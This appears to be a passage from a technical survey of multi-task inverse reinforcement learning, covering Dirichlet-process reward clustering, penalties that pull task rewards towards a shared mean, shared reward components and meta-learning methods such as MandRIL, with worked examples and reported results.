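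### Using the clusters for a new trajectory

After clustering M trajectories, the observer can use the results as a prior for the next one:

P(r | earlier results) = α/(α+M) · P(r | μ,σ) + Σ_k n_k/(α+M) · δ(r − r_k)

Here n_k is the number of trajectories in cluster k, and δ(r − r_k) puts all its probability on the reward r_k. With the six trips above, this gives the same weights of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. Bayes' rule then updates these weights using the new trajectory, and the method returns the average reward.

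Averaging makes sense because a policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had pointed out. The best policy under uncertainty is therefore the optimal policy for the average reward. If a newcomer is equally likely to be a library-lover or a café-lover, the average reward is 1.5 at the library, 1.5 at the café and 0 elsewhere. The café is the better choice because the library is one step farther away, which discounts its reward to 1.35.

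The 2011 method also averages the cluster rewards, but it has no α term, so it assumes that the newcomer comes from one of the known clusters. Choi and Kim allow for a new reward. To avoid more sampling, they replace the prior for new rewards with one point, the reward that best fits the new trajectory and the prior together. This shortcut probably gives too much weight to the possibility that the newcomer has a new reward, because it scores that reward on the same trajectory used to fit it.

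### Three tests

Choi and Kim compared their Dirichlet process mixture with EM clustering and with Bayesian IRL applied to each trajectory separately. The first test used an 8×8 grid divided into 2×2 regions, and moves failed 20% of the time. Each of three reward functions gave random values to a few regions, and each trajectory lasted 40 steps. With only a couple of trajectories per reward, clustering was unreliable and no better than separate fitting. With more data, both clustering methods did better than separate fitting. The Dirichlet process mixture beat EM whether EM had 3, 6 or 9 clusters.

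The second test used a three-lane highway with three simulated drivers. Two drove fast and avoided collisions, one preferring the left lane and the other the right. The third drove slowly and tried to hit other cars. Each driver supplied three trajectories, and Choi and Kim averaged the results over ten datasets.

| Method | Expected value difference | Clusters found | Difference for a new trajectory |
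|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fits | 0.52 | – | 0.41 |
| EM, K = 3 | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM, K = 6 | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior | 0.35 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when it had the correct number of clusters. It usually merged drivers into about two groups, while the spare clusters at K = 6 let it recover from a bad start. A wrong merge was much worse than not sharing at all, because it forced drivers with conflicting tastes to share a reward. The Dirichlet process mixture had about a third less error than separate fits, but those fits treated each driver's three trajectories as unrelated. The test doesn't show how close the method comes to what an observer with correct labels could achieve.

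The third test used the video game *Mario Bros.* and 12 trajectories, three from each of four players. One player collected coins and killed enemies, one only collected coins, one only killed enemies, and one ran straight for the end of the level. Because the game provides no table of transition probabilities, Choi and Kim replaced the Boltzmann likelihood with a form of IRL that needs only a simulator.

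The method found five clusters. Choi and Kim counted one misassigned trajectory, a coin collector's game grouped with the all-round player's. The method also put one of the enemy killer's games in its own cluster, whose learned reward penalised coins less. EM failed to separate the players properly even after 100 restarts. The learned rewards also led to recognisable play. Over 20 random levels, the coin collector's reward produced about as many coins as the all-round player's (21.6 each) but about half as many kills (1.6 against 3.1).

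### A maximum-entropy version

In *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) objected to the Boltzmann likelihood in Choi and Kim's model, which assigns probabilities one action at a time. The probability of a trajectory then depends on how many options the demonstrator passes along the way. Suppose the landing at the end of the corridor opens onto ten libraries, each worth 2. With η = 1, the Boltzmann model gives the café trip a probability of 31% and each library trip 6.9%, so the café trip is 4.5 times as probable as any one library trip, although it earns 1 rather than 1.8. Maximum-entropy IRL in its original form weights whole trajectories by their reward, which makes each library trip 2.2 times as probable as the café trip.

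Arora and colleagues combined that form of IRL with clustering in a single optimisation problem:

maximise Σ_d H(trajectories in cluster d) − H(π)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and π lists the share of trajectories in each cluster. Each cluster's expected feature counts must match those of its trajectories. The first term gives each cluster the most random behaviour that meets this constraint, as in ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. The second term favours few clusters, because H(π) is 0.69 for two equal clusters, 0.33 for a 90–10 split and 0 for one cluster. Gradient methods adjust the rewards and the assignments together.

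The Boltzmann model's behaviour may not be a fault, because someone who first chooses between the café and the corridor, and only then looks at the doors, would behave as it predicts. Weighting whole trajectories also brings back the problem Gleave and Toyer described, where the model treats demonstrators in uncertain environments as risk-seeking.

The application was sorting onions on a conveyor belt. Arora and colleagues saw workers at a farm's processing shed alternate between picking up one onion to inspect it closely and rolling several to check them quickly but less accurately. The 2020 tests used a simulated robot as the worker. *Min-Max Entropy Inverse RL of Multiple Tasks*, by Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, later used videos of people and a physical robot arm. Each cell below gives the number of blemished onions, then the number of good onions, that ended up in the reject bin, out of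 12 of each.

| | Inspecting, simulated | Rolling, simulated | Inspecting, physical | Rolling, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 4, 0 | 8, 4 | 7, 0 | 9, 4 |
| Arora and colleagues | 3, 0 | 6, 4 | 7, 1 | 9, 4 |
| Choi and Kim | 2, 0 | 5, 5 | 7, 3 | 9, 4 |
| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues | 3, 1 | 5, 4 | 6, 3 | 6, 4 |

The maximum-entropy method came closest to the demonstrator in three of the four tests, but only by an onion or two, and it tied with Choi and Kim's method at rolling on the physical robot. The better evidence is from simulation, where its value loss was consistently lower. In the later paper, the maximum-entropy method found the two techniques in most runs, though it sometimes merged them into one, while Choi and Kim's method mostly found three. It took 49 seconds on 96 trajectories, which was slower than Choi and Kim's method at 12 seconds but faster than EM at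 265.

### How reliable are the clusters?

The number of clusters still depends on the observer's settings. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, combined a Dirichlet process with maximum-entropy IRL and tried several values of α. Low values left the algorithm stuck in poor groupings and very high values made it slow, but values from 3 to 10 gave similar results. They then clustered 50 drives by simulated robot cars, half aggressive and half evasive. They got five clusters instead of two, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 drives. They attributed the three small clusters to erratic drives from the heuristic controller, and saw separating them as an advantage because it kept those drives from affecting the two main reward estimates.

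A method can find the right number of clusters and still put demonstrations in the wrong ones. The sampler in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* found three clusters in every run with three types of demonstrator, but the adjusted Rand index was only 0.48 to 0.58. This index measures how well two groupings agree, with 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The three types often behaved alike on randomly arranged grids, so many trajectories contained little evidence of which reward produced them.

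Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cluster the behaviour before inferring rewards. A neural network learns to place similar trajectories close together, a graph algorithm finds the groups, and single-reward IRL then runs on each group. The approach was tested in five simulated robot environments, where it grouped trajectories at least as well as a neural method that needs the number of groups in advance. It recovered the true groups perfectly in three of them. In a fourth, where an arm had to reach one of six targets, it found twelve clusters because the arm could reach each target with its elbow bent either way.

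Other recent work clusters people by their stated preferences. *MiCRo* (2025) treats chatbot raters as a mixture of K groups with different reward functions, though the designer still sets K. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) groups users with a variant of EM and trains one robot policy per group, as a compromise between one policy for everyone and one for each user. The older methods for recorded behaviour remain limited to small problems. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes an earlier study that used EM to sort students into types, with 17 discrete features, and notes that most such methods cannot handle large continuous state spaces.

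### What do the clusters share?

An obvious objection to clustering is that it shares data only within clusters. Arora and colleagues accept much of this, writing that their method, like the two earlier ones, treats the problem as several single-task IRL problems. Choi and Kim fix μ and σ in advance, so, as with any known prior, the posterior for a given grouping splits into one factor per cluster, each containing only that cluster's trajectories. Even if the library-lovers clearly avoid the storeroom, the observer learns nothing from them about how the café-lovers view it. In Gleave and Habryka's grid, the gold-seekers and silver-seekers agree about dirt, grass and lava, but a perfect clustering would separate them, and the observer would have to learn each group's view of lava from that group's demonstrations alone.

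The objection is slightly overstated, because two kinds of information do pass between clusters. Cluster sizes show which rewards are common, and this helps in interpreting a short new trajectory. A trajectory that could belong to several clusters also influences more than one reward estimate. But both effects fade as trajectories get longer and it becomes clear which cluster each belongs to, and neither helps estimate the café-lovers' reward for a room they never visit.

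Mone and colleagues' robot arm experiment shows how this can make the learned rewards less accurate. Neither elbow position earned more reward, but the method learned a separate reward for each. They measured the distance between the learned and true rewards, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The single-cluster rewards averaged 0.71, worse than the rival neural method's 0.62 when it was told there were six targets. When they combined the two rewards for each target by taking the higher value at each point, the distance fell to 0.54. Mone and colleagues suggest that future versions could use such relationships between rewards to avoid learning each one independently.

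A natural remedy is to learn μ and σ from all the clusters, as in the hierarchical prior of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf. But inferring each cluster's reward independently is useful when the tasks have little in common. Arora and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method doesn't need the rewards to be similar. Inspecting one onion and rolling several require different priorities, so pulling their rewards towards a common average could distort both.

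### When the difference is not in the reward

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, Choi and Kim, and Arora and colleagues all explain differences between clusters as differences in reward, and assume that everyone plans the same way. Choi and Kim use one rationality coefficient, η, for everybody. Suppose two people share the same tastes, but one has η = 1 and the other η = 5. If the model fixes η at 1, it can fit the more reliable person's choices only by making all their rewards five times as large. With enough data, it will put the two people in different clusters.

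Systematic bias can cause the opposite mistake. The observer will group the short-sighted library-lover, who always goes to the café, with the café-lovers. The other members of that cluster will then make the observer more confident that this person prefers the café. Clustering by behaviour first would not help, because both kinds of people do the same thing at this junction.

People can also switch goals partway through a trajectory, which clustering whole trajectories cannot represent. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, instead assign each step to a reward. A recurrent neural network that keeps a running summary of the trajectory replaces the fixed cluster shares ρ_j in EM. They applied the method to ten thirsty mice exploring a dark maze with 127 locations. With three rewards, it separated seeking water, returning home and exploring,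 and predicted held-out behaviour better than an earlier switching model. They still chose the number of rewards by hand.

Their controlled test used an agent that heads for one corner of a grid and becomes more likely to give up each time it meets a barrier. After c encounters, it turns back with probability 0.15c, up to 0.9. The method recovered both the original goal and the goal after giving up, and tracked the growing frustration. But because only the reward can change in its model, the method would presumably also infer a new goal when Shah and colleagues' time-inconsistent agent switches to the smaller reward, even if a person who made the same switch would later regret it.

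## How does maximum-entropy IRL pull related reward functions together?

Even with perfect clustering, an algorithm would have to learn separately how gold-seekers and silver-seekers value lava. Gleave and Habryka instead gave each task its own reward function and added a term that pulls the functions towards one another. They built on maximum causal entropy IRL because no Bayesian method had scaled to problems like robotics. Their method treats every task's reward as a weighted sum of the same features, R_i(s,a) = θ_i·F(s,a).

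### The penalty

For each task i, the learner maximises

J_i(θ_i) = log P(demonstrations of task i | θ_i) − (λ/2)‖θ_i − θ̄‖²

The first part is the causal log-likelihood, which sums the log-probabilities of the demonstrator's actions under the soft Bellman policy. The second part is a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the task's weights and θ̄, the mean of all the tasks' current weights. At λ = 0, the learner fits each task separately. As λ grows without limit, the tasks end up with the same weights, which is equivalent to pooling them.

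The penalty is also the logarithm of a Gaussian prior, apart from a constant. Maximising J_i therefore finds the most probable weights for an observer who believes each weight is normally distributed around the mean with variance 1/λ, so λ is the prior's precision. The model is a hierarchical prior like Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's, except that the observer sets λ by hand and keeps a single estimate of θ̄ and each θ_i instead of a distribution.

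To improve the weights, the learner follows the gradient

∇J_i = F(τ_i) − F(π_i) − λ(θ_i − θ̄)

F(τ_i) is the demonstrator's discounted feature counts, and F(π_i) is the counts that the current weights predict. Gleave and Toyer derive the first two terms by differentiating log π = Q_soft − V_soft. The derivative of V_soft is an average over actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so repeating this at each later time step gives the expected future feature counts. The third term pulls the weights θ_i back towards the mean θ̄. Changing θ_i also moves θ̄ slightly, but the extra terms this creates cancel because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

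(Gleave and Habryka's printed loss has a plus sign in front of the penalty, which would push the tasks apart. The gradient they print has the correct sign.)

Suppose the mean weights for the café, library and storeroom are 1, 2 and 0, and a newcomer's only recorded trip is to the storeroom. With the mean weights, the model predicts discounted counts of 0.29, 0.57 and 0.08 for the three rooms, while the recorded trip gives 0, 0 and 0.9, so the first step raises the storeroom's weight and lowers the other two. With λ = 1 and the mean held fixed, the weights settle at about 0.7, 1.5 and 0.7, and the observer still expects the newcomer to prefer the library. After ten such trips, the weights are about 0, 0.6 and 2.3. Without the penalty, the storeroom's weight would grow without limit after even one trip, because a larger weight always makes that trip more probable.

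### How strong is the pull?

A simpler approximation shows how the balance between the data and the mean depends on λ. Near its peak, a log-likelihood is roughly a parabola. Suppose a single weight would be θ̂ if the learner fitted the task alone, and each of n demonstrations supplies an amount h of information about it, where h measures how sharply the parabola curves. The learner then maximises

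−(nh/2)(θ − θ̂)² − (λ/2)(θ − θ̄)²

and the solution is a weighted average:

θ = (nh·θ̂ + λ·θ̄) / (nh + λ)

Suppose the shared mean is 1, the separate estimate is 6 and h = 1. With λ = 4, the mean has the same weight as four demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | λ = 0.4 | λ = 4 | λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 |

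If the demonstrations contain no information about a weight, h is 0 and the weight stays at the mean. This is how the method fills in the reward for lava cells that a demonstrator never went near.

The example holds the mean θ̄ fixed, but θ̄ includes the task's own estimate and moves with it. With three tasks, this weakens the pull by a third. If the other two estimates stay at 1, one demonstration at λ = 4 would then give an estimate of 2.4 instead of 2.

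A second, more important inconsistency in the formulas is that Gleave and Habryka's loss sums the log-likelihoods of all the trajectories, as the table does, but their gradient uses average feature counts. With averages, the data's weight doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations, so twenty demonstrations with the same separate estimate of 6 would still give 2. It is unclear which version produced their results.

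### The gridworld test

Gleave and Habryka tested the penalty on the 9×9 grid with reward functions A, B and A+B. They used up to 100 trajectories from the target task and 1,000 from each of the other two. Moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slipped to either side.

The method found a near-optimal policy in all five runs with two target trajectories, and in the best run with only one. Separate fitting needed far more trajectories, and pooling never produced a good reward for A or B.

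With no target trajectories, every method failed on A and B. The penalty method failed because its formula gives a task without data the average of the other tasks' weights. If A is the target, the other tasks are B and A+B, which both value gold, while only A+B values silver. The average therefore sends the agent to the gold, which is worth nothing under A. When a single trajectory from A is added, the model predicts visits to the gold cells that the demonstrator does not make, so the weights of those cells fall, while the weights of the silver cells on the demonstrator's route rise. The estimates for dirt, grass and lava are already about right.

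The paper's abstract says single-task methods need "hundreds of demonstrations" to solve the grid. The experiment stopped at 100 trajectories, so it did not test this claim. Several single-task runs were still earning negative total rewards by then, so reliable success may well take hundreds. But the plot shows the best of five runs, in which the paper's method needed one trajectory and the single-task method needed about 50. The paper's method also used 2,000 trajectories from the other tasks, so it saves data overall only if those demonstrations already exist or many new tasks will follow.

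The choice of λ mattered most when target data were scarce. Gleave and Habryka tried 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Results varied a lot between runs with the weakest penalty, as one would expect when a learner relies on one or two trajectories. They also varied a lot with the strongest, and Gleave and Habryka conjectured that it made the target's reward too sensitive to which trajectories the other tasks supplied. The middle value had the highest average performance and the lowest variance, so they used it in the main comparison. All three values reached near-optimal performance by about 20 trajectories. Gleave and Habryka chose λ by measuring performance under the true reward. Someone observing real people doesn't know the true reward and would have to choose λ another way, such as by testing how well the fitted rewards predict held-out demonstrations.

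### Does the penalty help in larger problems?

The grid has one weight per cell and known transition probabilities. In larger problems the reward is often a neural network, and Gleave and Habryka doubted that the penalty would work there. The reward can be much more sensitive to some network parameters than to others, so two networks with similar parameters can represent quite different rewards. Gleave and Habryka turned to meta-learning for these problems.

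Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later tested the same squared penalty on simulated robots, inferring a reward from a single trajectory while it was still unfolding. They trained θ̄ on 50 related tasks instead of using the mean of the current estimates. The aim was that a reward fitted with the penalty to one trajectory of a task would also explain the task's other trajectories.

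Each robot had to run at a target speed that varied by task. In a fourth test, simulated investors with different tolerances for risk traded the 30 Dow Jones stocks at their real 2021 prices. The table gives the average total reward (higher is better) over ten new tasks after the learner had seen the whole trajectory.

| | With penalty | Without penalty | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah robot | −215 | −387 | −182 |
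| Walker robot | −655 | −892 | −634 |
| Hopper robot | −477 | −670 | −422 |
| Stock trading | 387 | 257 | 403 |

The penalty also made learning faster. For HalfCheetah, performance was close to the demonstrator's after 400 of the 1,000 steps, compared with more than 900 without the penalty. This is better evidence than the gridworld results because the ten test tasks were new and the margins were large. However, some of the gain may come from the starting point, since the full method also begins its search at θ̄.

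### When is a common mean the wrong assumption?

A mean is a poor summary when people fall into opposed groups. If half the drivers on a road prefer the left lane and half prefer the right, the average shows no lane preference, which is true of none of them. The penalty pulls each driver's inferred reward towards that average, and with little data it will hide a real preference. The onion sorters in Arora and colleagues' work are a similar case.

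The penalty also applies the same λ to every weight. In the gridworld, the best penalty would be strong for lava, which the tasks agree about, and weak for gold and silver. A fuller hierarchical model could learn a separate variance for each feature, but not by maximising over λ and the weights together. If all the tasks have identical weights, the prior's density at those weights rises without limit as λ grows, so maximisation always favours complete pooling. The learner has to average over the possible weights instead, which requires much of the computation the method was meant to avoid.

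The penalty also causes a problem when people differ in reliability. Maximum causal entropy IRL fixes the rationality coefficient at 1, so, as in Choi and Kim's model, a more reliable person appears to have larger rewards. If two people with the same tastes have fitted weights of (1, 2, 0) and (5, 10, 0), the penalty pulls both towards (3, 6, 0). This makes the first person look more reliable than they are and the second less reliable.

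Finally, tasks may share almost all of their rewards but differ greatly in one. Someone walking to different destinations feels much the same about hills and mud each time, but the reward for reaching a given place changes completely when it becomes the destination. A squared penalty is far larger for one big difference than for many small ones with the same total, so it discourages the change that distinguishes one task from another.

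### A baseline reward with a few changes

Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, had built a method for this last case a year before Gleave and Habryka's paper. They assumed that a demonstrator has a baseline reward r_b for every state and changes it as little as possible to suit each task. The learner fits all the rewards together by minimising

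Σ_i [ −log P(demonstrations of task i | r_i) + D(r_i, r_b) ]

where D measures the difference between the task's reward and the baseline. (Their printed prior leaves out a minus sign and would make large differences more probable, not less.) The baseline is a separate neural network that the learner trains alongside the task rewards. If D is the squared difference at each state, the best baseline is the mean of the task rewards. This resembles the 2018 penalty, but it compares the rewards themselves instead of the parameters that produce them, which avoids the difficulty with neural networks.

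Li and Burdick also tried the Huber loss, which is quadratic for differences up to 1 and linear above that, so the pull stops increasing once the difference passes 1. In the example above, with λ = 4 and two demonstrations, the squared penalty gives an estimate of 2.7, while a Huber penalty of the same strength gives 4.

They compared these choices on simulated hilly terrain, where each task had a different goal but the cost of crossing each region stayed the same. They used 1 to 16 tasks, with 1 to 10 trajectories per task. Sharing clearly improved the correlation between learned and true rewards. The Huber loss did best on average, which makes sense for tasks that differ only at the goal.

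Another measure, based on entropy, did very badly, probably because its penalty is largest when r_i and r_b are identical. It converts the differences between the two rewards into a probability distribution and penalises that distribution's entropy. Identical rewards give a uniform distribution, which has the highest possible entropy.

Li and Burdick then applied the Huber version to six patients with spinal cord injuries. Each patient sat on a force sensor and leaned in the directions a physician called out, once with electrical stimulation and once without. Correlations between the learned rewards and the ideal reward for the instructed direction ranged from −0.39 to 0.50. Li and Burdick interpreted the variation as a sign that patients could follow some directions better than others, and suggested that physicians use the values when designing the stimulation.

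The study did not compare the method with separate fitting, so some of the low values could be poor inferences. The application also stretches the meaning of "reward", because the method cannot distinguish a patient who cannot lean to the right from one who does not want to. If the difficulty affects every task, the method will include it in the baseline, as it would a consistent planning error.

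### A common basis

Opposed groups call for a different kind of sharing. Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018), in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build each task's weights from a small set of common components:

θ_t = L s_t

Each column of the matrix L is a reward component, and s_t lists how much of each component task t uses. In driving, for example, one component might reward the left lane and another the right. The model can then use the same set of components for left-lane and right-lane drivers without pulling their inferred rewards towards each other. The prior on s_t favours lists that are mostly zeros, so each task uses only a few components.

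Their method, ELIRL, takes the tasks one at a time. It first runs ordinary maximum-entropy IRL on the new task to get a separate estimate θ̂_t. It then finds the combination of components that comes closest:

s_t = argmin_s (θ̂_t − Ls)ᵀ H_t (θ̂_t − Ls) + μ‖s‖₁

The matrix H_t corresponds to h in the shrinkage example. It measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves in each direction, so the method penalizes a mismatch more where the demonstrations are informative. The factor μ controls how strongly the method favours zeros. ELIRL then adjusts L to fit the new task better without going back to the old demonstrations, so the computation per task does not depend on how many tasks came before.

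Mendez and colleagues tested ELIRL on two sets of 100 simulated tasks. In one, agents moved on a 32×32 grid towards coloured objects they liked and away from those they disliked. In the other, drivers differed in their preferred lane and speed. ELIRL recovered rewards more accurately than separate maximum-entropy fits once it had learned from enough tasks. On the grid it took 17.1 seconds per task, compared with 16.6 for separate fits and 1,008 for a strong single-task method based on Gaussian processes. Each component they displayed rewarded the area around objects of one or a few colours.

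Later tasks also improved the rewards for earlier ones, because every reward uses the current L. The rewards for a few of the earliest tasks got worse, since their coefficients s_t no longer fit the revised components. Recomputing the coefficients took a fraction of a second and mostly fixed this. With that step, ELIRL also did better than the Gaussian-process method. All the demonstrators were simulated, and Mendez and colleagues used their knowledge of the problems to choose the number of components.

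*Basis for Intentions* (2022) describes a way to learn the components before seeing any demonstrations, by training an agent with ordinary reinforcement learning on many tasks in the same environment. An observer then has to infer only a short list of preferences from the demonstrations. In a gridworld and two driving simulations, the method recovered rewards up to ten times more accurately than pre-training with IRL. However, it requires reward functions for the training tasks, which an observer of people would have to invent.

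Tran and colleagues apply the idea to choice probabilities instead of rewards. They first fit a model that predicts each task's actions from k shared components, scoring each action by the logarithm of its probability divided by that of a fixed reference action. Many rewards are equivalent, so they choose one by assuming that a known weighted average of the rewards in each state is the same for every task. With that assumption, the reward in the maximum-entropy model is a linear function of the log-probabilities plus a constant term. The learner can therefore convert the k components into rewards and combine the results, instead of solving a separate problem for each task. The method skips the step that makes each task's probabilities add up to 1, but this had little or no effect on accuracy.

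With 128 tasks, the method was about 4 to 13 times faster than running the same reward calculation on each task separately. It also did better than a four-group version of clustering. In states that a task's own demonstrations had missed, clustering did equally well in the driving domain, but in navigation and recommendation its correlations with the true rewards were only 0.24 and 0.35, less than half those of the shared components.

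Sharing components works only if people with sufficiently varied preferences visit each state. If everyone who reaches the landing has the same tastes, the observer cannot tell from their choices what someone with different tastes would do there, however many trips are recorded. Tran and colleagues prove that their method can recover rewards without data from every task in every state, but the tasks that do visit a state must together cover all the shared dimensions of preference. To test this, they deleted observations from the tasks that were most informative about one dimension. Errors grew mainly in that dimension, and they grew more than when the same number of other observations were deleted.

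### Other kinds of sharing in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly link tasks through something other than a shared mean. In *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) train one controller and one reward model for an industrial plant that runs in several modes. An extra input, inferred from past operating data, represents the current mode. This lets the rewards vary in ways that a penalty for moving away from one point would discourage. They tested the method on two chemical and biological reactors.

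*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) groups unlabelled demonstrations and runs maximum-entropy IRL on each group to learn its preferences, but infers one set of hard constraints for everybody. In the gridworld, lava would be off limits in all the tasks, while preferences for gold and silver would vary by group. This suits cases where everyone agrees absolutely on what to avoid, whereas the 2018 penalty also allows for a task where lava is only slightly less bad than usual.

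*Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shares a classifier across related tasks. Given one demonstration of a task, the classifier predicts whether an expert at that task would take a given action in a given state. It is trained on demonstrations of many related tasks, and its prediction then forms part of the reward for a new one. The other part rewards the agent for getting closer to states that the expert visited. In maze, block-stacking and robot-arm tests, agents succeeded 81.2% of the time, an average of 24.7 percentage points above the best competing method for each task. But because this reward is designed to train a robot and depends partly on the agent's own practice runs, it is less suitable as a description of what the demonstrator wanted.

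Tran and colleagues' aim is closer to that, since they want to predict how people would behave if their environment changed. They tested this in the recommendation domain by increasingly withholding each simulated user's favourite genre. Their method's results did not decline as users spent more time in states missing from their own records, while the results of two single-task methods fell by about 17 percentage points for each additional tenth of their time users spent there. However, the simulated users followed the maximum-entropy model exactly, and Tran and colleagues list validation on real behaviour as an open problem.

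## How does meta-learning make one demonstration enough?

The penalty that pulls the tasks' reward parameters towards a common mean compares those parameters directly, which makes little sense when they belong to a neural network. Meta-learning avoids this comparison by training the algorithm on many tasks to do well on a new task after seeing very little data from it.

Some researchers use this idea to learn a starting point for the reward network, so that a few steps of ordinary training on one or two demonstrations produce a good reward. Others train a second network to turn a demonstration into a short list of numbers that describes the task, and the reward then depends on those numbers. Either way, "one demonstration" refers only to the new task. In the experiments below, the algorithms first learned from demonstrations of 2 to 1,000 other tasks.

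### Learning where to start

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which makes repeated small changes to the parameters, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With little data and few steps, the result depends heavily on the starting parameters, which programmers normally choose at random. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed learning them instead. Their method, MAML, looks for the starting parameters θ that minimise

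Σ_i L_i^test(θ − α∇L_i^train(θ))

Here L_i^train is the error on a few examples from task i, L_i^test is the error on other examples from the same task, and α is the step size. The expression in brackets is the result of one gradient descent step from θ, called the inner step. The outer loss measures how well the adapted parameters do on examples not used in the adaptation.

Meta-learning differs from fitting one model to all the tasks, because two starting points can give the same predictions but different learning speeds. Suppose half the people who reach the landing prefer the library and half prefer the storeroom. As in the earlier example, η = 1 and everyone enters their preferred room 88% of the time. A reward network with two parameters, u and v, computes the library's lead over the storeroom as u × v. The single reward that best fits everyone's trips has a lead of zero, and a network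 with u = 0 produces that lead for any v.

Now the learner sees one new person enter the library and takes one gradient step with α = 0.4. If v = 0, nothing changes, because a small change to either parameter alone leaves the lead at zero. If v = 1, the predicted chance that this person chooses the library next time rises from 50% to 55%, and if v = 3, it rises to 86%. Bayes' rule gives 79%, since the person might prefer the storeroom and have chosen the library by mistake. MAML's outer loss is lowest at v ≈ 2.6, where a single step also gives 79%. The starting point therefore contains information about how much people differ, which is lost in a fit to the average.

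*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) gives a similar example with sine waves of random height and phase. The average of all such waves is zero everywhere, so a network trained on all of them together learns a flat line. A meta-learned network also starts close to a flat line, but after 32 gradient steps on ten points from a new wave, it reproduces the whole wave well.

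### A starting point for rewards

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied MAML to maximum-entropy IRL and called the result MandRIL. Their reward network takes a picture of a map and assigns a reward to every cell. For each training task, the algorithm splits the demonstrations into two sets and does the following:

1. It finds the maximum-entropy policy for the current reward and computes E[μ], the number of times that policy would be expected to visit each state.
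2. It compares E[μ] with μ_D, the average number of visits in the first set of demonstrations, and takes the inner step φ = θ − α∇L_train(θ), where ∇L_train(θ) = (∂r_θ/∂θ)(E[μ] − μ_D).
3. It computes the maximum-entropy loss of the adapted reward r_φ on the second set of demonstrations.
4. It changes θ to reduce that loss, summed over a batch of tasks.

The inner step makes the same comparison as feature matching, but uses state visits instead of feature counts. Multiplying the difference by ∂r_θ/∂θ converts it into a change in the network's parameters, so cells that look alike tend to gain reward together.

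Changing θ is the difficult part. A different starting point means a different reward, a different policy and different predicted visits, and the algorithm has to follow this whole chain. Xu and colleagues show that the effect of the reward on the predicted visits is a covariance:

∂E[μ]/∂r = Cov[μ]

If the policy tends to visit two cells on the same trips, raising the reward of either one increases the predicted visits to both.

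For a new task, the learner only has to repeat the inner step on whatever demonstrations it has. Xu and colleagues trained with one to three inner steps, but performance on new tasks kept improving with up to 20 steps.

### In what sense is the starting point a prior?

Xu and colleagues describe what MandRIL learns as a prior over rewards, which is literally true for simple models. In *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018), Grant, Finn and colleagues explain that in linear regression with squared error, stopping gradient descent after k steps gives the same answer as combining the data with a Gaussian prior centred on the starting point.

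The parabola from the shrinkage example shows why. If the data alone would give the estimate θ̂, and h measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves, then k steps of size α from a starting value θ₀ lead to

θ_k = θ̂ + (1 − αh)^k (θ₀ − θ̂)

Each step closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. A penalty of strength λ around θ₀ would give the same estimate if

λ = h / ((1 − αh)^(−k) − 1)

As before, let the starting value be 1, the separate estimate 6 and h = 1. With α = 0.2, the results are:

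| Gradient steps | Estimate | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 0.01 |

One step has the same effect as the penalty with λ = 4, while 20 steps almost remove the prior's influence on this parameter. As with the penalty, a parameter keeps its initial value if the demonstrations provide no information about it.

The equivalent λ also depends on h, and therefore on the new demonstrations. If h were 4, one step would correspond to λ = 1. A proper prior would not change with the data. For a neural network, the likelihood is not a parabola in the parameters, and Xu and colleagues call the Gaussian interpretation a coarse approximation in that case. MandRIL also returns a single reward, with no measure of its uncertainty.

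### SpriteWorld

Xu and colleagues tested MandRIL on SpriteWorld, a navigation problem with graphics from the video game *StarCraft*. Each task has three sprites, small images of buildings or characters, drawn from a set of 100. This gives 161,700 possible tasks, or three times as many if tasks with the same sprites but different goals are counted separately. The demonstrator heads for one sprite, avoids the other two because touching them carries a large penalty, and prefers some kinds of terrain, such as dirt over grass.

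Xu and colleagues trained the learner on 1,000 tasks and then tested it on 32 new ones. It received demonstrations on one map, shown as an 80×80-pixel image, and had to assign rewards to a 20×20 grid. They then rearranged the objects and measured the expected value difference on the new map, so memorising the demonstrated route would not help.

MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations. A reward network trained from scratch needed about 20 to match it. Two other meta-learning methods, which fed the demonstrations into a network as an extra input, fitted the first map but did badly on the rearranged one. MandRIL also did best when the test used sprites that had not appeared in training.

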